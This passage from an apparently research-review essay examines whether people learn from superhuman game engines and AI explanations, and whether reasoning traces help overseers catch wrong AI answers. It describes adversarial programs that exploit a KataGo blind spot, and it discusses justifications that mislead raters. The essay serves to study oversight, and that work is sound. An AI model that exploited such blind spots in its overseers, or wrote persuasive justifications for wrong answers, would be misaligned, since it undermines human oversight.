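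In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, another superhuman engine, instead of Leela Zero. They evaluated 5.8 million moves by professionals, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The improvement is therefore not just an artifact of how Leela Zero rates moves. However, KataGo isn't a fully independent check, because professionals have studied with it too and the two engines may share some errors.

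The 2023 study also tested whether players had simply memorised the engine's moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. (Karlsson's essay mistakenly gives this figure as a share of the improvement.) When the researchers removed those moves, the quality of the remaining 60% still rose after 2016.

The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose as well. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before in the database, so a player could hardly have memorised the best reply to the whole position. Quality also rose for moves that players made right after an opponent departed from the engine's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

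These results make it unlikely that players only recited long sequences, but they may have memorised smaller things, such as how an engine handles a corner. Much of the opening takes place in the corners, where the same local patterns recur in games that differ elsewhere on the board, so a player can use a memorised pattern in a whole-board position that nobody has seen before. A player who remembered the engine's second-best move would also be counted as departing from its choice. Players may have memorised punishments for common mistakes too, since an engine shows those to anyone who tries the mistake. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation.

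The researchers suggest that AI encouraged players to try new moves. In each game, they identified the first move that created a sequence that had not appeared in earlier games. After 2016 and 2017, these moves came earlier in the game. They also improved, from about 0.61 points worse than other moves to about 0.09 points worse. Adding 600,000 moves from simulated games between engines to the earlier records hardly changed the trend in novelty, so players were not just repeating new openings they had seen an engine play.

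This result could support either side. AlphaGo's victories with unorthodox moves may have convinced professionals that their conventions were unnecessary, in which case the moves alone were enough to start the change. Lee Sedol said AlphaGo made him wonder whether the moves he had known were right. But a player with an engine at home can test a new idea before risking it in a tournament, which would explain why the new moves got better as well as more common. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other programs in 2017 as a single event.

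### Did the players learn to judge the engine?

The measure in the 2023 study, like the Human-AI Gap, treats the engine's evaluation as correct. A player who rightly rejected a bad recommendation would score worse, so these studies can't show whether professionals became better at noticing an engine's mistakes.

A weakness in KataGo offers some evidence on this question. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play well by ordinary standards. It won by steering the game into positions where a large group of KataGo's stones forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's. KataGo misjudges such a group as safe and corrects the error only when it is too late to save the stones. Leela Zero has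 a similar weakness.

By then, professionals had been studying engine analysis for about five years. Players knew that engines made some kinds of mistake, such as misreading ladders, but they had apparently missed this one until a program trained to find errors exposed it. They had little reason to look for it, because the positions rarely arise in normal games and someone preparing for a tournament gains more from studying an engine's usual strong play than from searching for its rare blunders. Still, their experience suggests that people can learn a great deal from an AI's analysis over several years without discovering where it fails badly.

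KataGo's developers tried to make it robust by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which found new versions of the same trick.

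The weakness was much easier to exploit once people knew about it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on both studies, learned the method from records of the adversarial program's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked program on a Go server, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at settings that normally make them far too strong for humans. Professionals also had game records from AlphaGo, but the records Pelrine studied showed an engine losing. A professional who studied with Leela Zero saw thousands of its recommendations, but very few examples chosen because the engine was wrong.

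## Do explanations teach people more than answers do?

The Go studies can't separate the effects of strong moves, feedback, practice and continuations, but other studies come closer. In the most useful ones, people learned with an AI and then made decisions without it, and researchers compared those decisions with those of people who had different help or none. These studies covered chess and everyday questions about food and exercise, and most of the learners were far from expert.

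### Learning without explanations

Early chess computers improved players who were weaker than the machines, without explaining anything. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) measured the effect by comparing players in Western Europe, where the computers went on sale in 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, where they were almost impossible to get until 1989. It used their results in tournament games against other people.

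Ratings in the two regions followed similar trends before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989. Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points on average, which makes someone rated 2,000 about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. This average includes people who never used a chess computer, so the effect on users was probably larger. Players with few local chess events gained more. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the computers helped by standing in for scarce human opponents.

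Players with access to chess computers were less likely than players without access to turn an opponent's serious mistake into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation is that computers don't lose concentration, so people who train against them get little practice at punishing lapses. Soviet chess training may also have taught this skill better for unrelated reasons. But if Gaessler and Piezunka are right, a person can improve at a task by practising with a reliable machine and still be poorly prepared to notice errors.

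People who are simply told what to do may learn less than people playing a chess computer, who have to find their own moves. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), however, an AI's suggestions neither improved nor harmed learning. People played a game in which they intercepted moving targets worth different numbers of points, and the researchers varied when each person received the AI's suggestions for the best actions.

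An AI can also help people by giving feedback on their own decisions. On the free chess site Lichess, players can have an engine analyze a finished game. The engine shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been, without giving reasons in words. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed about 52,000 players through up to 50 games each against chess programs and measured how accurate their moves were in later games.

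Players who had analysed more games did not play better overall. Each analysed loss was associated with a rise in accuracy of 0.05 points on a 100-point scale, and each analysed win with a fall of the same size. Players analysed about 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses, although stronger players were more willing to analyse a loss.

Even the benefit of analysing losses disappeared when Riedl and Bogert controlled for motivation. Keen players analyse more games, and they would improve more even without the engine. Players chose for themselves whether to use the feature, so the researchers had to estimate the effect of motivation. They used two factors that should affect whether a player analyses a game but not how well they play: whether the player had already discovered the feature, and how many games other people analysed that day. The first is a doubtful choice because keen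 players probably discover the feature sooner.

The average player in this study analysed only about one game, so we can learn little from it about professionals who study with an engine for hours. But it shows how easily the effects of motivation can be mistaken for learning from AI. This mistake is less likely in the comparison of Go players inside and outside military service, because conscription determined who went without an engine.

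### Adding reasons to chess moves

*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) included a group that got answers without reasons, which researchers need to find out whether a reason adds anything. Sixty people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts completed three daily sessions of simple endgames. In each session, they played three games without help, three with their group's help, and three more without help.

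One group never received help, and another saw the best move highlighted. The other two groups saw the highlighted move with a written reason. A program wrote these reasons by turning the factors that weighed most in the engine's evaluation, such as danger to the king, into sentences. For one of these two groups, the reasons also included captures, checks and upcoming checkmates, which the engine's evaluation does not list as separate factors.

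The group with these extra reasons won significantly more of the unaided games, and played significantly better moves in them, than the group that practised without help. It also won more games than the group that saw only highlighted moves, but its moves were not significantly better. Neither the highlighted moves alone nor the reasons drawn only from the engine's evaluation produced a significant improvement over practising without help.

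This is some of the most direct evidence that reasons teach more than answers, but it is fragile. Each group had only about 15 people, and the two groups with written reasons did not differ significantly from each other. The reasons also came with other help. Players who proposed a move from the worst third of those available got feedback, in the form of a warning that explained what was wrong with it. And a beginner who reads that checkmate is near learns what to look for as well as why a move is good.

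Das and Chernova also asked participants whether they thought they had improved. On the first day, the groups' win rates did not differ significantly, but people who had received the fuller reasons already rated their improvement higher than people who had seen only highlighted moves. They may have noticed real progress that was too small to show up in so few games. A good explanation may also make people feel they have learned before they have.

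Schut, Tomašev and colleagues worked with much stronger players in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in the journal PNAS in 2025). They tried to teach four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

The researchers first had to find ideas that people might not already know. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version had probably learned something there late in its training. In each position, AlphaZero's search produced a preferred sequence of moves and several inferior ones. The researchers then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that distinguished the preferred sequence from the others. They represented the pattern as a vector v that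 satisfies this condition:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity t steps into the preferred sequence, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same step of an inferior one. The condition means that the pattern is at least as strong at every step of the preferred sequence as at the same step of the inferior one. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The method favours vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant activity.

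To filter the resulting concepts, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each one, then checked whether it chose the right moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts as useless for teaching. The researchers also discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could reconstruct them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

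Each grandmaster then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of the variations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried to solve, without help, new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
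|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle.

One position shows what a player can learn from the variations. The grandmaster had moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, so that Black would advance a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, which in one variation allowed White to give up the queen for a long-term advantage. AlphaZero supplied only the variations, but the grandmaster worked out from them why provoking the pawn was clever and explained it in writing. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before seeing AlphaZero's moves, and two of four new ones afterwards.

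The study had no control group of grandmasters. The grandmasters may have improved because they had warmed up, they had realised that the puzzles called for unusual moves, or the later puzzles were easier. The researchers did run a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. A similar control for the grandmasters, or a group that saw AlphaZero's first move without the variations, would have shown much more about what helped them learn.

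### Leaving the decision to the learner

The most informative experiments outside games are in Gajos and Mamykina's *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants met each fact three times, first in a test, then in a question with some form of help, and finally in a test without help.

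Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the possible improvement. For someone who improved:

Learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A person who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. In each of the three experiments, every participant received three kinds of help, each for different facts. Two kinds were the same in every experiment. Participants were told after answering whether they were right, either with or without the relevant fact. The third kind came from a simulated AI.

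| Help on the middle question | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, after answering | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Right or wrong plus an explanation, after answering | 0.325 | 0.354 | 0.320 |
| AI recommendation and explanation, before answering | 0.206 | – | – |
| AI recommendation and explanation, after a first answer | – | 0.121 | – |
| AI explanation without a recommendation, before answering | – | – | 0.342 |

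People had only two meals to choose from, so being told "not quite" also told them the correct answer. The first two rows therefore compare people who got only the answer with people who also got a reason, and those who got the reason learned roughly twice as much. That result held in all three experiments. The final test asked about the same fact in a different meal, so knowing the earlier answer helped little, while the explanation stated the fact people needed. These experiments tested whether people can remember and apply a fact, not whether they can follow a long argument.

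When the AI gave a recommendation with the same explanation before people answered, they chose better on that question but learned no more than from being told whether they were right. When it gave only the explanation, they had to work out which meal the explanation supported, and they learned about as much as from full feedback. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants confirmed this. The recommendation seems to have let people skip the explanation.

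The second experiment complicates this account, because committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice did not help people learn. They scored 0.121, against 0.354 when they received the same explanation as definite feedback. Other researchers have used this method to help people judge AI advice, and it might be expected to make them think harder about it. But participants knew that the AI might be wrong and that they could ignore it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have read feedback more carefully than optional advice, or may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining the explanation with what they knew.

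No group received a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiments can't show whether an explanation adds anything to a recommendation. When the explanation appeared alone, arrows on the screen drew attention to it, whereas they otherwise pointed to the recommended meal. The simulated AI was also always right. If an explanation had been wrong, people who had to draw their own conclusion from it might have learned the wrong fact just as well. The benefit was also uneven. With the explanation alone, people who enjoy mental effort scored 0.388 and others scored 0.255.

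### Explaining the mistake a person would probably make

Someone who would have chosen differently from the AI wants to know why their own choice is worse. People can learn from an explanation that comes with a recommendation if it answers that question. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations designed to do so.

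Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable, including its intensity and its indoor group setting. A contrastive explanation notes that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle than pilates but does less for flexibility.

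To produce such explanations, a system has to predict what a person would choose. Buçinca and colleagues scored each exercise by how well it matched a character's fitness, goals and preferences:

Score = w · g(character, exercise)

The vector g describes how well the exercise matches on each dimension, and w says how much each dimension counts. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an expert's choices and another from the choices of ordinary people. When the simulated AI was right, it recommended the exercise with the highest expert score. The exercise with the highest score under ordinary people's weights, apart from the AI's own choice, became the predicted human choice. The system then compared the two exercises on each dimension, using the expert's weights:

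Δ = w ∘ g(character, AI's choice) − w ∘ g(character, predicted human choice)

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Positive entries of Δ favour the AI's choice, and negative ones the human choice. GPT-4, a language model, turned these differences into sentences.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the help their group received, then five more alone. The results below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

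| Help during the 14 questions | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| AI's choice contrasted with the predicted human choice | 47% |

People who saw the predicted human choice learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. Both groups received recommendations from the same AI, so the difference came from the content of the explanations. After correction for the number of comparisons, people who saw one-sided explanations did not learn significantly more than people who had no help. Explanations that used a random alternative were only marginally worse than those that used the predicted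 human choice, so it isn't certain that the prediction matters.

These participants learned even though the AI recommended and defended a plausible mistake on four of the 14 questions. The participants in the nutrition study learned nothing extra from an AI that was always right. The nutrition participants also saw explanations that mentioned only what separated the two meals, so contrast alone can't account for the difference. One possible reason is that the exercise questions kept drawing on the same few principles, while participants in the nutrition study saw each fact explained once. Another is that seeing the predicted choice alerted people to a mistake they were likely to make.

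### Learning from chatbots

Recent experiments have mostly compared people using a chatbot with people using a search engine or no AI, so they don't separate the effects of answers from those of explanations. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had received help from an AI were less persistent and did worse when they later worked alone.

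A chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar topic is usually an explanation, which makes comparisons with search engines more relevant. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which people learned about a topic from either an AI or Google, then wrote advice for a friend without using either. Those who had used the AI wrote shorter, less distinctive advice, which raters found less helpful. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports similar findings from experiments that may include the same one.

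People who use a search engine have to read several pages and put the explanation together themselves, while a chatbot gives them a finished one. The result fits the nutrition experiments, in which people learned more when they had to finish the reasoning themselves. But Cash and colleagues also report that the AI users spent less time learning. These users might have done as well as the others if they had spent as long reading the chatbot's answer.

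### Which ingredient teaches most?

The evidence that people learn from simply seeing good decisions is the weakest. People showed no measurable learning from highlighted chess moves or from suggested actions in the target game. But these experiments were short, so they are weak evidence about professionals who study thousands of strong moves.

Feedback helps more, but how much depends on what comes with it. Feedback that gave only a verdict taught people little about nutrition, and adding a reason about doubled what they learned. Chess players improved over years of practice against computers that gave no explanations, probably because each game forced them to make decisions and deal with the consequences.

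The idea that people learn more when they have to work through reasons has the best experimental support, mainly from the nutrition study and its replication. It would also explain why Go players benefited from testing their own ideas against an engine's continuations. But the nutrition study used one-sentence facts and measured learning within a single short session, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on professionals or on long reasoning traces.

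People in the nutrition study learned most when they did not see the AI's recommendation. An overseer will rarely learn this way, because the recommendation is what an overseer has to judge. Most products show the recommendation and the explanation together, and participants who saw both learned no more than those who were told only whether they had been right.

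## Does a visible reasoning trace help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An AI's reasoning is useful to an overseer if it helps them judge the answer in front of them, even if it teaches them nothing lasting. Palod and colleagues, whose integral problem appeared at the start, ran the experiment closest to the Go comparison, because their groups differed only in what they saw beside each answer.

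### Five groups judging the same AI

The participants were high-school graduates recruited online. They knew enough maths, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but most could not solve problems from an elite engineering entrance exam. Palod and colleagues wanted this combination because people who can solve a problem have little need for an explanation.

The study had five groups of 25 people, although the published percentages imply that two of the groups had 24. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest came at random from the exam set. Participants first said whether they knew how to solve the problem, and those who said yes gave their own answer. They then saw R1's answer, along with any other material their group received, and said whether it was right. They earned $3 plus 25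 cents for each correct verdict. The researchers expected the session to take 20 minutes, or about two and a half minutes per problem, which is little time for a trace that can run to more than a page.

The last two columns of the table show discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c), calculated from the study's published acceptance rates. These values are not in the study itself.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
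|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The one-sided explanation is a post-hoc argument that the answer is correct. People who saw only the answer were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and even the two best groups were right only about 60% of the time.

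### Persuasive, informative or both?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Participants accepted 57.3% of all answers shown alone and 64.5% of those shown with the trace. With the trace, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Participants given the dual explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, and the researchers call it the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

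The acceptance rates don't fit this conclusion very well. People with the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people with the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made people more willing to accept any answer, with d′ staying at 0.16, they would have accepted about 70% of wrong answers by the time they accepted 75% of right ones, rather than the 54% they actually accepted.

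If the trace had raised d′ to 0.57 without moving the threshold, people would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly as the dual-explanation group did. On these figures, the trace and the dual explanation improved discrimination about equally, but the trace also made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. An overseer for whom a missed error is very serious would still prefer the dual explanation, because it left the threshold almost unchanged.

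Two other claims in the study seem to conflict with its tables. It reports that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. A footnote attributes the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge. The study also says that only the dual explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. But the summary group also accepted more right answers, by 5.6 points, and rejected more wrong ones, by 3.2 points.

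These results don't establish that traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The standard error of each d′ is about 0.18, so the difference of 0.41 between the trace and the answer alone has a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to +0.9. The interval should probably be wider, because this calculation treats every verdict as independent, but each person gave eight verdicts and half of the verdicts concerned the same four problems. Even with independent verdicts, a study would need nearly 80 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size. The difference of 0.04 between the trace and the dual explanation is far too small to distinguish from chance.

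Palod and colleagues also fitted regressions that allow for differences between participants and between problems. The odds of a correct verdict were 28% lower with the answer alone than with the dual explanation, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). But the odds with the trace were 1.01 times those with the dual explanation, so if this result is evidence that the dual explanation helps, it is nearly as good evidence that the trace does. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the dual explanation than with the answer alone, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0.

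The regressions give somewhat better support to a narrower finding. When the AI was wrong, the odds of accepting its answer were 1.7 times as high for people with the one-sided explanation as for people who saw both sides (p = 0.017). They were 1.4 times as high for people with the trace, but that difference was not significant.

### Who gained from the trace

The results vary greatly with what participants said about their knowledge of each problem. This table shows the share of correct verdicts.

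| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer immediately" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Dual explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew how to solve a problem did best with the bare answer, since they could compare it with their own. This is only weak evidence that the trace harmed them, because the 63.6% appears to be 7 correct verdicts out of 11. The columns for people who were unsure or lost contain far more verdicts. These people did slightly worse than guessing without any reasoning, and 12 to 14 points better than that with the trace.

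Palod and colleagues recommend the dual explanation for people who aren't confident of solving a problem. Among those who could not solve the problem, however, the trace did slightly better. The dual explanation did best among those who thought they might solve it with more time. The summary did little for this group, and 45% of the answers they accepted with its help were wrong, perhaps because it leaves out the calculations they could have checked.

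After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of dual ones, 64% of summaries and only 56.5% of traces, although the trace was the only one of the four that R1 wrote before answering. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reported a similar result from separate user studies, in which readers rated R1's raw traces less interpretable on every dimension than summaries, post-hoc explanations or traces built to be correct.

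Participants judged answers better when they found the trace unhelpful. Those who found a trace helpful accepted most answers, whether right (55 of 62) or wrong (43 of 51). Those who found it unhelpful accepted 20 of 38 right answers but only 11 of 49 wrong ones (all counts are worked back from percentages). Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.8, compared with 0.2 for those who found the trace helpful.

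Participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong has an obvious reason to call its reasoning unhelpful. The ratings therefore don't establish that a satisfying trace lulls people or that a frustrating one keeps them alert. R1 may also ramble more when it is getting a problem wrong, and a reader who can't follow the calculus could still notice the rambling and treat it as a warning. In line with this, participants called the trace unhelpful more often when the answer was wrong (49 times in 100) than when it was right (38 in 100), though a gap of that size could be chance.

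### Readers who could do the work themselves

Zhu and colleagues tested more capable people, and their result resembles the first column of the familiarity table. Their 19 undergraduates had passed an entry test in which they judged AI solutions to maths problems and pointed to the faulty steps. In the main study, they had up to four minutes per problem and no scratch paper, and they were right more than 80% of the time with or without the justification. They could evidently work out a good deal in their heads, so the justification was little help.

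Three small AI models judged the same 40 answers, and their average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they also saw the justification. Part of that rise comes from how Zhu and colleagues picked the problems. For half the set, they chose cases that AI raters had misjudged when they saw only the answer, so accuracy without the justification was bound to be near 50%.

In a third condition, the AI raters saw only the answer but could reason briefly before giving a verdict. They scored 85.0%, the same as when they saw the justification but did no reasoning of their own. When they saw the justification and could also reason, they scored 90.8%. Reading the justification helped these raters about as much as reasoning for themselves, which would explain why it had no measurable effect on students who were already doing their own reasoning.

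### Larger experiments

In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot that got five of the ten right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning. A third group saw a full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

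| Shown | Problems solved, out of 10 | Trust in the AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer on request | 5.46 | 3.80 |

Every group beat the chatbot's own score of 5, so people were correcting some of its mistakes, but the summary did not help them correct more. The difference between the first two groups is −0.07 problems, with a 95% interval from about −0.37 to +0.23, which rules out an improvement of more than two or three percentage points on this task. This result is much firmer than any in the smaller study, where the summary's apparent 4.4-point gain in accuracy could easily have been noise.

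The full trace made people significantly worse, by about 0.7 problems. The cause is unclear. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries, but the traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, because GPT-5's own traces are hidden. Fernandes and colleagues kept only problems on which the two models scored the same, but their explanations may still have differed in clarity. Some participants may also never have pressed the button.

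Participants also rated their confidence in each of their own answers. They rated a right answer higher than a wrong one about 59% of the time when they saw the answer alone, 59% with the summary and 56% with the full trace, comparing answers from the same person. Guessing would give 50%, and the differences between groups were not significant. Seeing the reasoning therefore didn't make people better at knowing which of their own answers to doubt. People with the full trace overestimated their scores most, by 2.4 problems, compared with 1.7 for those who saw only answers.

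A larger experiment gave people a good reason to overrule the AI. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. In the first 20 cases, participants and the AI both saw ratings of a candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which they knew the AI didn't have. This rating counted for more than either of the others in the formula that determined who should be hired. Participants made a decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation with no reasoning, one paragraph of reasoning or several paragraphs, and decided again.

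| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, participant knows more | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing the AI's reasoning raised agreement most where agreement was least justified. People who saw it also benefited significantly less from their extra information, an effect Chen and colleagues call crowding out. The last column somewhat exaggerates the harm, because reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 cases, when the AI was the better judge, leaving the group that saw it less room to improve.

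The displayed text was also not quite a reasoning trace. The researchers had a model rewrite the raw output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as three reasons for the final decision, worded as though the writer were still deciding. The brief version kept only the first line of argument. Both versions are therefore similar to the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance most in the exam study.

One smaller experiment had a more favourable result. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025), in *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, gave 84 people an AI assistant for analysing data. Those who could see its chain of thought were significantly better at getting an accurate picture of the data from the assistant. Seeing it also improved how well they did the task, but only indirectly. In data analysis, a chain of thought can show which column the assistant used or how it read the question, and a user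 can check such things without redoing the work, which isn't possible with a step in an integral.

People do react to what the reasoning contains. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had 68 people check simple factual claims, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI gave the same answer with either sound reasoning or reasoning with a planted flaw, such as a statement that Miami is in California. Acceptance fell from 94% to 86% when the reasoning was flawed. In the Miami example the answer was right, so a reader who rejected it for its bad reasoning had noticed a real error but reached the wrong verdict. A single closing sentence in which the AI expressed confidence or doubt had a larger effect, with acceptance ranging from 96% to 84%.

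*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that people also respond to an AI's arguments on questions of common sense, where they hardly need its help. People gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible various answers were, and their ratings shifted when they read an AI's argument for an answer, against it, or both.

In all the experiments, displayed reasoning made people trust an AI more or accept its answers more often. In the two largest, that extra trust brought little or no improvement in judgement when people already had something to contribute. Full traces seemed to help in the exam study and hurt in the law-test study. The participants' abilities may partly explain this difference. The exam participants scored close to chance without help, whereas the people solving logic problems were outperforming the AI before they saw any of its reasoning.

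### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Whether reasoning helps must also depend on the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to score verifiability, meaning how far a justification lets a reader check whether the answer is correct. A rater judges each answer first without its justification and then with it. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was correct. The score is the average, over the four groups, of the share of second verdicts that are correct:

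v_bal = ¼ × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

The figures below are for Tulu 3.1, a small open model, answering multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with three AI models as raters.

| Group | The AI's answer | Verdict without the justification | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Wrong | Accepted | 32.0% |
| v₂ | Wrong | Rejected | 83.5% |
| v₃ | Right | Rejected | 49.4% |
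| v₄ | Right | Accepted | 94.1% |

The average is 0.648. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, as does one who guesses or who repeats every first verdict.

Because the score counts the four groups equally, it can exceed 0.5 even when a justification makes a reader less accurate. Suppose a reader's first verdicts are right 84% of the time, and seeing a justification leads the reader to correct half of the wrong verdicts but reverse a quarter of the right ones. The score would be 0.625, but the reader's accuracy would fall to 71%. A careless rater whose mistakes vary randomly between readings would also score above 0.5 without learning anything from the justification. The score is therefore more useful for comparing justifications under the same raters than for deciding whether to show one.

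Zhu and colleagues used this measure to compare seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to score lower. On the same academic questions, DeepSeek V3 was right 83% of the time and Tulu 63%. But when DeepSeek was wrong, its justifications were much more likely to mislead raters. After reading the justifications, raters caught 5% of the DeepSeek errors they had missed at first, compared with 32% for Tulu. They still rejected 27.5% of the DeepSeek errors they had caught at first, compared with 83.5% for Tulu.

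This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek argues more deceptively. A stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on hard questions, where a rater would struggle to judge any justification. The evidence is also limited where models make almost no errors, as DeepSeek made only about three on 200 competition maths problems. The pattern has exceptions too. Llama 4 Maverick got 90% of those problems right and had the highest score of all seven models on them.

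Following a single model through its training avoids some of these difficulties. Zhu and colleagues did this for Tulu and for OLMo 2, another small open model, on four sets of questions each. Their tables show the overall verifiability score rising between the base model and the finished one in all eight cases, although they describe verifiability as stagnant. The rise came mainly from right answers, which raters found easier to confirm as the models became more accurate. Wrong answers did not become reliably easier to catch. In six of the eight cases, raters became somewhat better at catching errors they had first missed, but in all eight they became more likely to abandon a correct rejection.

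Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler wording all lowered the score on grade-school maths for each of three models, and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Making only the models' least confident justifications sound uncertain had little more effect than making every justification sound uncertain, because the models' confidence often didn't reflect whether they were wrong.

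Two methods of rewriting the justification raised the score. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the justification with several other attempts at the same problem, notes where they disagree, and rewrites it to show which steps are doubtful. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 in all six comparisons on maths, mostly by helping raters catch errors, but it didn't reliably help on factual questions. For those, the researchers used oracle-rephrase, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim. The rewritten justification then explicitly marks any claim that is false or that the stronger model could not verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 in all six comparisons.

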